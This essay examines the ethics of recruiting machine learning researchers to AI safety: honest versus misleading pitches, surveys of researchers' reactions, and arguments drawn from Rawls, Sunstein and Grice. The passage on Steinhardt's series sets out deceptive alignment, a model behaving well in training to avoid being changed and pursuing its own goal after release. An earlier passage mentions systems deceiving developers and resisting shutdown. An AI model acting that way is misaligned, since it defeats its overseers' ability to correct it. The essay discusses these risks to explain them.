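# Adapted framing and concealed motives in recruiting researchers to AI safety

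## Background: who is recruited to AI safety and what the recruiter may leave out

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This makes safety harder than in most engineering, because developers cannot fully predict what a trained system will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, covers problems ranging from chatbots stating false facts to systems that nobody can bring back under control. Some researchers work on robustness, which means that a system behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when someone is deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

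Part of the field exists because people fear catastrophic risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes human control. The fear usually involves superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it slightly less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

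The argument for fearing a loss of control over AI starts from an ordinary fault in training. Developers reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, or they show it examples from which it draws the wrong lesson. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old location. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal might give its developers false information, conceal what it was doing and resist shutdown. If it also had access to power grids or cloud computing, people might never regain control.

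Experts disagree about nearly every step. Some think extinction is plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Estimates of the risk are personal judgements and vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher at 99% and another at effectively zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has said 10% to 20%. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction.

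Anyone who believes a number like that will want the people who understand these systems to work on the problem, but in 2015 very few did. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was considering whether donors should fund the area, and its overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) found two small institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants, so money was arriving faster than people who could use it. GiveWell also thought that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. Closing that gap would take technical skill that philosophers and donors did not have. The nonprofit distributing Musk's money invited proposals for, among other things,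 summer schools on AI and society for AI graduate students and postdocs, who were early enough in their careers to change direction.

### Why recruiters changed the subject

Many of the researchers AI safety recruiters hoped to attract wanted nothing to do with the field. David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the work of making AI act in line with human intentions, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compares the suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

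The argument for AI risk put people off partly because it was hard to test. Its best-known illustration was a factory AI that keeps making paperclips until it has turned the whole Earth into them, and no experiment on a 2015 model could confirm or refute it. Even GiveWell, which thought the risk worth preparing for, called the argument "highly speculative". The distance of the threat also put people off, and it still does. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts who responded agreed that AI able to outperform humans was too far away to be worth worrying about.

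The engineering framing presents AI safety as the practical problem of making machine learning systems behave as intended, without arguing from superintelligence. Olah (2016) used this framing when he announced the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". A researcher introduced to the subject this way can design an experiment and publish the result without having an opinion about existential risk.

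Adapted framing doesn't have to be dishonest. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to begin with technologies "working as intended", at potentially much higher stakes, and warns against jumping straight into "existential risk". But the listener still hears about the catastrophe, a few minutes later than she otherwise would. The guide goes on to offer a plain-language version in which AIs become far smarter than humans and people may be unable to control them, and it prefers the words "human extinction" to the jargon.

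AI safety research also shifted partly towards pragmatic, experimental work around the time OpenAI was founded, according to *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined the company in 2021. The history treats Paul Christiano as the shift's main public advocate. Christiano still worried about superintelligence. In September 2026, according to Axios, he wrote that without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of it. For people like him, practical experiments were a way to try to prevent that catastrophe.

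The overlap between research with immediate uses and research on AI safety makes a recruiter's conduct hard to judge. A method that keeps a model reliable when its inputs change would be useful in a hospital this year, and it might also help with a system that could overpower its makers. A recruiter can describe such work accurately without mentioning why she does it.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and reticence

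Lying means saying something one believes is false so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which gives the example of Sophie, who tells Nicole "I didn't get any homework today" when she did. Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her. If Sophie had forgotten about the homework, she would have been wrong but not lying. This definition also requires a statement, so an omission can't be a lie. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, by Carson, argues that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement, though some psychologists use the word more broadly.

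Misleading means causing a false belief on purpose without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with Valentino last night. Some philosophers also call it misleading when a speaker causes a false belief by accident, but we can learn little about a recruiter's honesty from an accident.

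Withholding a fact means not volunteering it, without doing anything to make the listener believe otherwise. For example, a man who is looking for another job has lunch with a colleague and doesn't mention it. Carson distinguishes withholding from both lying and deception, which seems right here.

The line between withholding information and deceiving is less clear when the listener already believes something false. Suppose a colleague reads in the news that the chief executive resigned for health reasons. You know that the company forced him out for mismanaging funds, and you say nothing. The philosophers R. M. Chisholm and T. D. Feehan would call this deception by omission. Under a stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have not deceived your colleague, because a deceiver has to bring about the evidence for the false belief and you did not write the news story.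 A colleague who had no view about the resignation would only be "in the dark".

Reticence is a deliberate choice not to mention one's concern about catastrophe or superintelligence to an audience. It can be innocent or not, depending on what a person does to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer who worries about both decides not to raise the subject at a family dinner and talks about her new flat instead. She has only withheld something. But if her father asks what is worrying her and she replies that her rent has gone up, which is true, hoping he will think that is her only worry, she is misleading him.

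### Ana's four pitches to Ben

Ana is a hypothetical machine learning researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She studies robustness only because of that risk. If she stopped believing in the risk, or came to think robustness research did nothing to reduce it, she would work on something else. She wants Ben, a second-year doctoral student, to join her, and she has four versions of the pitch.

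- Full pitch: "I study robustness because I think there is about a 20% chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and I think this work makes that less likely. Plenty of good researchers think I'm wrong. The results are useful for ordinary systems too, so you don't have to agree with me to do the work."
- Silent pitch: "I study why models that pass their tests break when the inputs change, and how to prevent it. The problems are hard and you have the right background. Come and work on them with me."
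- Minor-reason pitch: "I do this because deployed systems fail. A model can pass every test and still go wrong in its first week of real use. Come and help me fix that."
- Denying pitch: Ana gives the silent pitch, and Ben asks whether she does this because she is afraid of an AI catastrophe. "No," she says, "that has nothing to do with it. I just like hard engineering problems."

The denying pitch is a lie. The silent pitch contains nothing false, and whether Ana merely withholds her motive or does something worse depends partly on what Ben already assumes about her. The minor-reason pitch is harder to classify. Deployed systems do fail, and many people study robustness for that reason, but Ana is not one of them, and "I do this because" is a claim about her own motive. A strict listener could call the pitch a lie, while a more lenient one would say that she named a true reason for doing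 the work and let Ben assume it was hers.

Ben has practical reasons to care which version he hears. A doctorate takes years, and Ana's motive will affect which problems she picks and determine when she drops them.

### What recruiters still leave unsaid in 2026

If Ana conceals her motive, she conceals less than she would have ten years ago. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post got over 110 million views, according to Axios, and Hubinger publicly backed him. Goedecke noted in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many people could not believe AI researchers meant such warnings, and that some took them for a publicity campaign. Ben has very probably heard that some people in AI safety fear extinction, but he still does not know whether Ana does, or whether she would act on that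 fear.

Saying so probably also carries less professional risk than it used to. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Yet people in the field still complain that others hold back. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urged people in 2025 to say what they believe, especially if they work in AI policy. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls people advising his campaign group, ControlAI, to talk to politicians about "current issues" instead. Both complaints concern politics more than universities, so they are only indirect evidence about how people recruit students.

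A recruiter's own estimate of the chance of an AI disaster is the easiest thing to leave out. She can also make it sound lower than it is by arguing that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. Nate Soares of MIRI objects to this argument in the discussion under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, because he thinks hardly anyone who has studied the question believes the chance is "really small". Ana could sincerely tell Ben that a 1% risk would justify the work, and he would have no reason to guess that her own estimate is 20%.

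When a recruiter expects human-level AI to arrive matters at least as much to a student. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Ben has to write a thesis, so he would want to know whether his recruiter expected the decisive events to come before he finished it.

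A recruiter may also want AI companies to stop developing superintelligence. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a statement calling for a prohibition on this work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it (full text in Hardin). The signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a person can hold this view and still work in the industry. But a student who hopes to work at one of those companies might still want to know that his recruiter wants to halt its central project.

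A recruiter may also leave out doubts about the research itself. *What just happened?* argues that work done in the name of safety helped the three leading companies advance AI, to the point where "alignment research" is no longer reliably good for the world. This is one insider's view, and it is disputed. A recruiter who half believes it has a reason to leave it out of the pitch, apart from any worry that superintelligence sounds strange.

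## Choosing a framing: what machine learning researchers respond to

If Ana only wants Ben to enjoy her pitch, she has some reason to leave out catastrophe. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports that machine learning researchers who rated eight introductions to AI safety gave the lowest ratings to the two that argued most directly for catastrophic risk. But the study was a small pilot and did not measure recruitment.

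### The Gates and Burns pilot

Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from the 2021 programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 took part. Each read all eight pieces, which took about three and a half hours, and rated every piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and could see who had written each one.

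Five of the pieces came from the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Another was a talk by Gates about interviewing roughly 100 researchers on arguments for AI safety. The other two came from Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who analyse AI risk but were not machine learning researchers. In the table, pieces with similar scores share a place.

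| Piece | Session in which people read it | Place for liking | Place for agreement | Place for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
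| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 5 | 4 | not placed | 4 |
| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In written comments, respondents also said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears, and asked for arguments that were "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns admired the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, but concluded that material popular among effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, may not work on machine learning researchers.

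The order at the top could be due to chance. Steinhardt's mean score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the study calculated that a gap this large would turn up about 29% of the time even if the true means were equal. That calculation assumes that different people rated each one, but the same people rated both, so a test on the difference between each person's two scores would have been better. Carlsmith's place at the bottom looks more certain, since he came last or joint last on every scale.

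Still, a researcher can like an essay without changing their thesis topic because of it. Gates and Burns did not ask whether a piece had changed anyone's estimate of the risk or count how many readers went on to do safety research. A good article on a different subject could have come first on all three scales.

The ranking also can't show that talk of extinction put people off. Carlsmith's talk was about extinction, but it was also philosophical, and Carlsmith was not a machine learning researcher. Any of these could explain the low marks. To separate them, someone would have to give researchers two versions of one essay under the same author's name, only one of which mentions catastrophe. Because the order was fixed, people also came to Cotra's argument straight after Carlsmith's and may have carried their annoyance over.

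Gates's talk complicates the simple lesson. It ranked second even though it was about how researchers had responded to arguments about AI risk, Gates is not an AI researcher, and it came sixth in a long series. The participants may have enjoyed hearing what their colleagues thought, or they may have been polite to someone running the study. Either way, they didn't give low ratings to everything that mentioned the danger.

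### How openly the favourite piece discusses danger

The respondents read the introduction and first three posts of Steinhardt's series *More is different for AI*. In the introduction, he contrasts two ways of thinking about risks from machine learning. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, while those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments such as the paperclip factory. He mentions an "existential threat to humanity" once, as something the Philosophy side believes AI systems with the wrong objectives could pose. But he writes that most machine learning researchers significantly underrate that side, and he says at the outset that he cares about risks from future systems.

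The posts that follow build slowly to a strange conclusion. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) begins with the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. The next post defends thought experiments as a way of anticipating such changes. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* then works through deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and stops once people are using it.

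Suppose a model plans far ahead and has a goal that differs from the one its designers reward. If it pursues its own goal during training, training will change it. So it does better to produce exactly what the designers reward, which leaves it unchanged, and to pursue its own goal after release. Steinhardt says he first found this argument "pretty crazy and implausible". He lists several reasons why it probably won't happen as described, including that nobody has explained why a model would come to maximise a reward of its own. But he ends up expecting something like it, with many of the details different.

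Steinhardt closes with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in Chicago. It would have done nothing at 56 layers, but at 57 it would have killed everyone nearby if left alone. Enrico Fermi built it knowing where the threshold was, and he had rods to control the reaction. Steinhardt thinks AI researchers don't know of a comparable threshold and have no equivalent of the rods.

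The best-liked piece is fairly frank about long-run danger. In it, Steinhardt warns that a future model might deceive the people training it and that the change could come suddenly. He doesn't say how likely he thinks extinction is or argue that it will happen. A recruiter who cites the pilot as a reason to talk only about today's failures has misread it. The pilot fits at least as well with the advice to start from something researchers already accept, admit which parts of the argument are weak, and then make the claim that sounds odd.

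### What Hobbhahn learned from more than 100 conversations

As a master's and then doctoral student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, in chats, talks and poster sessions. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that most were more open to the subject than he had expected. Senior academics dismissed it more often, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors.

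They disliked alarmism. When he gave existential risk as the reason for the work, people were less likely to take him seriously, and some suspected him of wanting attention. He understood the reaction, because he is sceptical himself when someone claims, without explaining how, that nuclear power plants will end civilisation. He got further by opening with a technical problem, such as our inability to see why a model gives the answer it does, and asking what might go wrong with a much more powerful model. He generally found it easier not to mention existential risk "unless people actively asked me to".

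Hobbhahn's replies to readers make this look rather different from Ana's silent pitch, although it sounds similar. When one reader pointed out that his poster referred to "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, he explained that many of the conversations did reach existential risk, usually after about 30 minutes. He advised against starting there. He also thought tone mattered a great deal, and that a speaker who says there are plausible arguments for extinction and that experts are very uncertain persuades more people than one who says everybody is going to die.

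Hobbhahn's other main piece of advice was to explain rather than convince. At first he had tried to win people over, which made most conversations feel like failures and left him less willing to take criticism seriously. Later he explained why some people work on AI safety, showed how it might connect with the listener's own field, and let listeners draw their own conclusions. For example, a student working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, might hear about the problem of designing those rewards. Hobbhahn says that concrete options were always the most helpful, because academics have to publish and know that changing fields can end their careers.

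Very few people changed what they worked on, even among those who agreed that the problem was serious. Many instead described their existing topic as safety research. A recruiter could easily mistake them for successes, since they are friendly and use the right words.

Hobbhahn's account is useful because he describes what happened after people seemed to agree with him, but it relies on his memory of his own conversations. He didn't assign openings at random, and over the same years he became more senior, his pitch improved and the models got better. One reader also objected that if speakers avoid mentioning existential risk, people will go on misunderstanding what AI safety is about. Hobbhahn had often met this misunderstanding, with many academics assuming he meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

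### What happened when researchers heard the argument directly

Gates had already tested a much less guarded approach in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates directly presented two steps of the case for worrying about AI, that systems could have mistaken goals and that they could resist being shut down. The researchers were divided on both. Some objected that developers would catch faults through testing, or would solve the problem in the normal course of their work.

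When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Neither effect amounts to recruitment, and people may exaggerate a conversation's influence when the interviewer is the one asking. Also, no comparison group heard a gentler version. But the results count against the idea that researchers stop listening when someone raises the danger.

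Few of the researchers Gates interviewed were ready to switch fields. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The true share was probably lower, because Gates had tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Hobbhahn met the same obstacle. A well-chosen research problem might remove it, but leaving catastrophe out of the pitch would not.

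### Whether the aversion persists

Field came closer than Gates and Burns to testing the framing itself. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings: the Russell piece from the earlier pilot, an old warning by the technologist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading.

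Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant difference between the readings. This is weak evidence that framing doesn't matter. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages took under five minutes to read, and they differed in author and style as well as in how much they said about catastrophe. Russell's passage got the best reception. One respondent complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", much like the complaints in the 2022 pilot.

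Field's more interesting result is that, before reading anything, 77% of the researchers he surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves research and that the people who talk about it most are exaggerating, and Ben may well be such a person. About 9% of the sample already worked on safety, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the 77% may be too high for the field as a whole.

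Even a survey question about extinction can annoy a senior researcher. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers for their forecasts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

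Of those who took part, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Ana's 20% is four times the median, but it would not have made her an outlier at a machine learning conference. These answers are now three years old, although *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used them in November as the human benchmark for estimates from 241 AI models.

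More recent surveys suggest that the subject is no longer taboo. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Leading researchers also say things in public that would once have embarrassed their colleagues. Christiano, for instance, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

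But researchers who worry about AI worry about different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 risk areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. AI systems with dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, well above the 12.5% expected from random choices but far from a consensus. The five-year limit may have hidden some concern about later disasters. Many people who agree with Ana that AI is dangerous will be more worried about a different danger than hers.

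A recruiter can misjudge this if she judges by the people who come to hear her. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken, about ten times the median in the 2023 survey. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked two years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. Ben had not selected himself in this way, because Ana approached him.

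No published experiment from 2026 seems to have given researchers different pitches and counted who joined. The best guess from other evidence is that researchers are much less averse to the topic than they were in 2022 but still dislike drama and claims without a mechanism. The old rule never to mention extinction to machine learning researchers is probably out of date, though the advice not to open with it may still be sound.

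### Baum's case for fitting the message to AI designers

Seth Baum made the general argument for adapting the message several years before any of these studies. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) observes that a safe design is useless unless the people who build AI choose it. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which push them from outside with rules or payments, from intrinsic measures, which get them to want safe designs. He thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic motivation mattered at least as much.

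His reason is that even a rule's effect depends on how people feel about it. Dog owners mostly obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, although officials rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against the ban. AI designers who feel lectured by outsiders could react the same way. So Baum recommends studying the social psychology of AI researchers, choosing messengers they respect, and framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them. He had little research on AI designers to draw on, and he took his examples from other areas, such as environmental protection.

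Later findings on researchers fit his view reasonably well. Gates and Burns's respondents wanted to hear from other AI researchers, and Hobbhahn did better with technical problems than with appeals to fear. A message can also draw on plenty of real common ground. Baum (2018) argued in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that people who care about present AI and people who care about future AI could unite around their shared interest in the technology.

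The best objection is that a message can become more appealing by asking for something different. A commenter on Gates and Burns's results worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on topics that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Steinhardt's introduction shows how that could happen in Ana's field. The Engineering and Philosophy sides both care about robustness, but the Philosophy side may regard the failures of self-driving cars as temporary, expecting developers to fix them by collecting more data. It worries more about situations where humans could not supply the right data even in principle.

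Suppose Ana tells Ben that she wants to stop deployed models from failing in their first week. He could sensibly spend three years gathering better data from hospitals. That work would be useful and would be what she asked for, but it would do very little about the risk that made her recruit him. The pitch would fail by Baum's own standard, because an intrinsic measure is supposed to make people want the intended result, and Ben would want a different one.

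This objection applies when the framing removes the information a researcher needs to choose the right problem. Not everything Baum recommends does this. A respected messenger can still state the real reason for the work, and so can a speaker who begins with a technical example. Ana could try to make up for the missing information by giving Ben the exact problem she wants solved. That might work for one paper, but it would work less well for a doctorate, in which he will make hundreds of choices without her.

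### What speaks for each of Ana's pitches

The silent pitch has the most support as an opening. It starts with a technical problem, fits the five minutes Ben has at a poster session, and spares him an argument about extinction before he knows whether the research interests him. But if Ana never goes beyond the technical problem, Hobbhahn's experience doesn't support her approach, because his conversations often reached the larger risk and he discussed it when people asked.

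In the minor-reason pitch, Ana also gives a reason for doing the work, which Ben is likely to wonder about. Almost any machine learning researcher will accept failures of deployed systems as a reason. But none of these studies compared a recruiter who gave a substitute motive with one who gave none, so the extra benefit of saying "I do this because deployed systems fail" is a guess. Hobbhahn's listeners were interested in the technical problem, which the silent pitch already includes.

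The full pitch lets Ben pick problems that Ana thinks are important and notice when his work has drifted away from them. Gates's interviews suggest that many researchers can hear the argument directly and keep thinking about it for months. In line with Hobbhahn's advice, Ana also admits that good researchers disagree with her and tells Ben he can do the work without sharing her view. The pitch's weak point is its first sentence, which gives the 20% figure before Ben has heard about any experiments.

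She could fix that by starting with the technical problem, letting Ben ask about it, and then telling him about the 20% in the same conversation, well before he commits himself. This keeps most of what the evidence favours in the silent pitch and loses very little of the full one. For part of the conversation, Ben would still know the problem but not the motive. Andrew Critch's onion test, a rule for what an outer layer of information may hide, is relevant to whether that is acceptable.

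The only reason for Ana to deny that she fears a catastrophe is that she might keep a student who would leave if he knew the truth. But a student who asks her about it has already thought of the possibility and is still talking to her, so the truth may not drive him away.

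## Deciding whether a pitch translates or misleads

Ana would describe her work differently to Ben, to a hospital manager and to a colleague who shares her fears, and that is not wrong in itself. To tell a fair translation from a misleading one, we can ask what she changed, whether she may argue from reasons that do not move her, what Ben will conclude from what she says and leaves out, and whether he has a claim to know her motive. Philosophers mostly developed the tools for answering these questions with other people in mind, such as citizens who disagree about religion or scientists who advise the public, and some of the tools fit a recruiter better than others.

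### What the recruiter changed

Changing the vocabulary is usually harmless. Ana can say "the inputs change" where a paper on robustness would say "distribution shift", and Ben understands the same thing. One check is to imagine Ben telling Ana's closest colleague what he understood. If the colleague would recognise the project, Ana has translated it. She would fail this check if she said "unexpected behaviour" when she meant a system that kills people, because Ben would probably picture a chatbot giving a wrong answer.

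Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, defends this sort of adaptation. She points out that different audiences need different framings of the same facts, and that a journalist can be less precise than a researcher and still be honest about what is uncertain.

A recruiter with mixed motives can also change the emphasis. Someone who cares about both hospitals and human extinction might talk mostly about hospitals to a medical researcher. We can check whether she is overemphasising a reason by asking what she would do if it disappeared. Ana would carry on if deployed systems stopped failing tomorrow, so their failures are not a motive she could emphasise.

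A benefit that isn't the recruiter's own motive can still be a reason for a researcher to do the work. Philosophers distinguish the reasons that count in favour of an action from the reasons that move a particular person to do it. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking for the sake of his lungs might mention how much money he would save. The saving is real, and the patient may care about it more than about his lungs. The doctor would mislead him only if she said she had raised the subject because she was worried about his finances.

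Changing the stated motive is more serious because Ben depends almost entirely on Ana to tell him what her motive is, whereas he can check a claim about robustness by reading papers or running an experiment.

In the full pitch, Ana states her motive and adds a reason that might appeal to Ben, while in the silent pitch she gives only reasons that might appeal to him. In the minor-reason and denying pitches, she replaces her motive with another.

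### Arguing from reasons one does not rely on

The philosopher John Rawls considered a similar problem among citizens who hold different religious and moral doctrines but live under the same laws. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker guesses at the listener's basic beliefs and argues from them. For example, an atheist who wants a believer to support religious toleration might argue that, on the believer's own view, God sets limits to human liberty. The atheist doesn't believe this himself, but he is offering the believer a ground for toleration that she could consistently accept.

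Rawls adds that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain what he is doing and say that he does not assert the premises. Otherwise the believer might mistake the atheist for a fellow believer, give his argument extra weight for that reason, and later rely on him about something where their beliefs lead to different conclusions.

Ana's position is a little better than the atheist's, because she does believe that deployed systems fail. But Ben could make the same mistake about her. She would meet Rawls's condition if she said, "If you care about hospitals, you already have a good reason to do this work, though it isn't mine." The full pitch has much the same effect, since Ana gives her own reason and then tells Ben he doesn't have to agree with her. In the minor-reason pitch she presents the borrowed reason as her own, which Rawls's condition rules out.

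Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, defends the practice as a way to reach at least some citizens who do not yet accept the ideals of political liberalism. He responds to the objections that the speaker is insincere, that she is practising cultural imperialism, and that she lacks the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

The charge of insincerity is much weaker once the speaker discloses what she is doing. She then claims only that if you believe one thing, you have reason to accept another, and she can make that claim without believing the first thing herself. The worry about authority is harder to dismiss. An atheist may misunderstand a believer's religion, and Ana may misunderstand Ben. She might assume that a second-year student wants a tractable problem and a quick publication when he, like her, has been losing sleep over the risk. She could avoid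 this mistake by asking him what he cares about before choosing an argument.

Rawls also thought people gain something by revealing their deeper reasons. In what he calls "declaration", each person sets out her own doctrine, without expecting others to share it, and shows how it leads her to support the common political ideals. In a dispute over public money for church schools, he says, each side may come to doubt the other's loyalty to basic constitutional values, so both would be wise to explain where their views come from. If Ben heard from someone else that Ana feared extinction, he might wonder whether she cared about good engineering at all. In the full pitch, she can explain that she cares about it because of that fear.

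A recruiter should not rely too heavily on Rawls, who was writing about how citizens justify laws that everyone must obey. There, it may not matter much whether people give their real reasons. *Motive Matters* describes the view that nobody expects citizens' public reasons to match their private convictions directly, provided the reasons are "truly public". This is fairly plausible for a law, whose text is the same whatever its supporters wanted from it. It is less plausible for research with Ana, because her motive will keep affecting what she and Ben do after he agrees to join.

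In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more direct defence of leaving reasons out. He observed that people often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. Some want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because a rare plant may contain a useful medicine. They can support the same law without settling who is right. Sunstein thought it was often good to keep quiet about the deeper question, since this let people live together and show each other respect.

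Much AI safety research works this way. Ana and a hospital engineer could both want a test that shows when a model is facing unfamiliar inputs. They could build it together without discussing extinction, and Ana would not have tricked anyone. Sunstein gives her a good answer to anyone who thinks she must persuade her collaborators to share her concerns before working with them.

But people can agree in this way without anyone giving a false reason. The person who values nature for its own sake doesn't have to pretend to be interested in medicines. So Sunstein's idea supports the silent pitch but not the minor-reason pitch.

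The agreement may also break down when the deeper reasons no longer support the same work. Rawls's example is the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Each side put up with the other because it could not win, and either would have imposed its own faith given the chance. Ana has no such hostile plan, but her commitment to robustness is also conditional, and she might stop working on it while hospitals still needed it. She and Ben could probably finish a six-month paper before that happened, but she is much more likely to leave during a doctorate, and Ben would then have an unfinished thesis.

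### What Ben hears in the words and in the silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate things they never say. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy student that mentions only excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Anyone reading it will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) adapts the example so that the student is brilliant and the professor, who wants to push her out of the profession, deceives the reader with two compliments.

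Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. It depends on the listener's assumption that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving relevant information and enough of it. The reader knows the professor has seen the student's work and a reference is supposed to describe it. The professor would have praised the work if he had anything good to say about it, so presumably he had nothing good to say.

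Ben can reason in the same way when Ana says "I do this because deployed systems fail":

1. Ana is telling him why she does the work, and she knows the answer better than anyone.
2. If she had a much more important reason, naming it would have been more informative and would have taken one more sentence.
3. She is being cooperative, as far as he can tell, so she would have named it.
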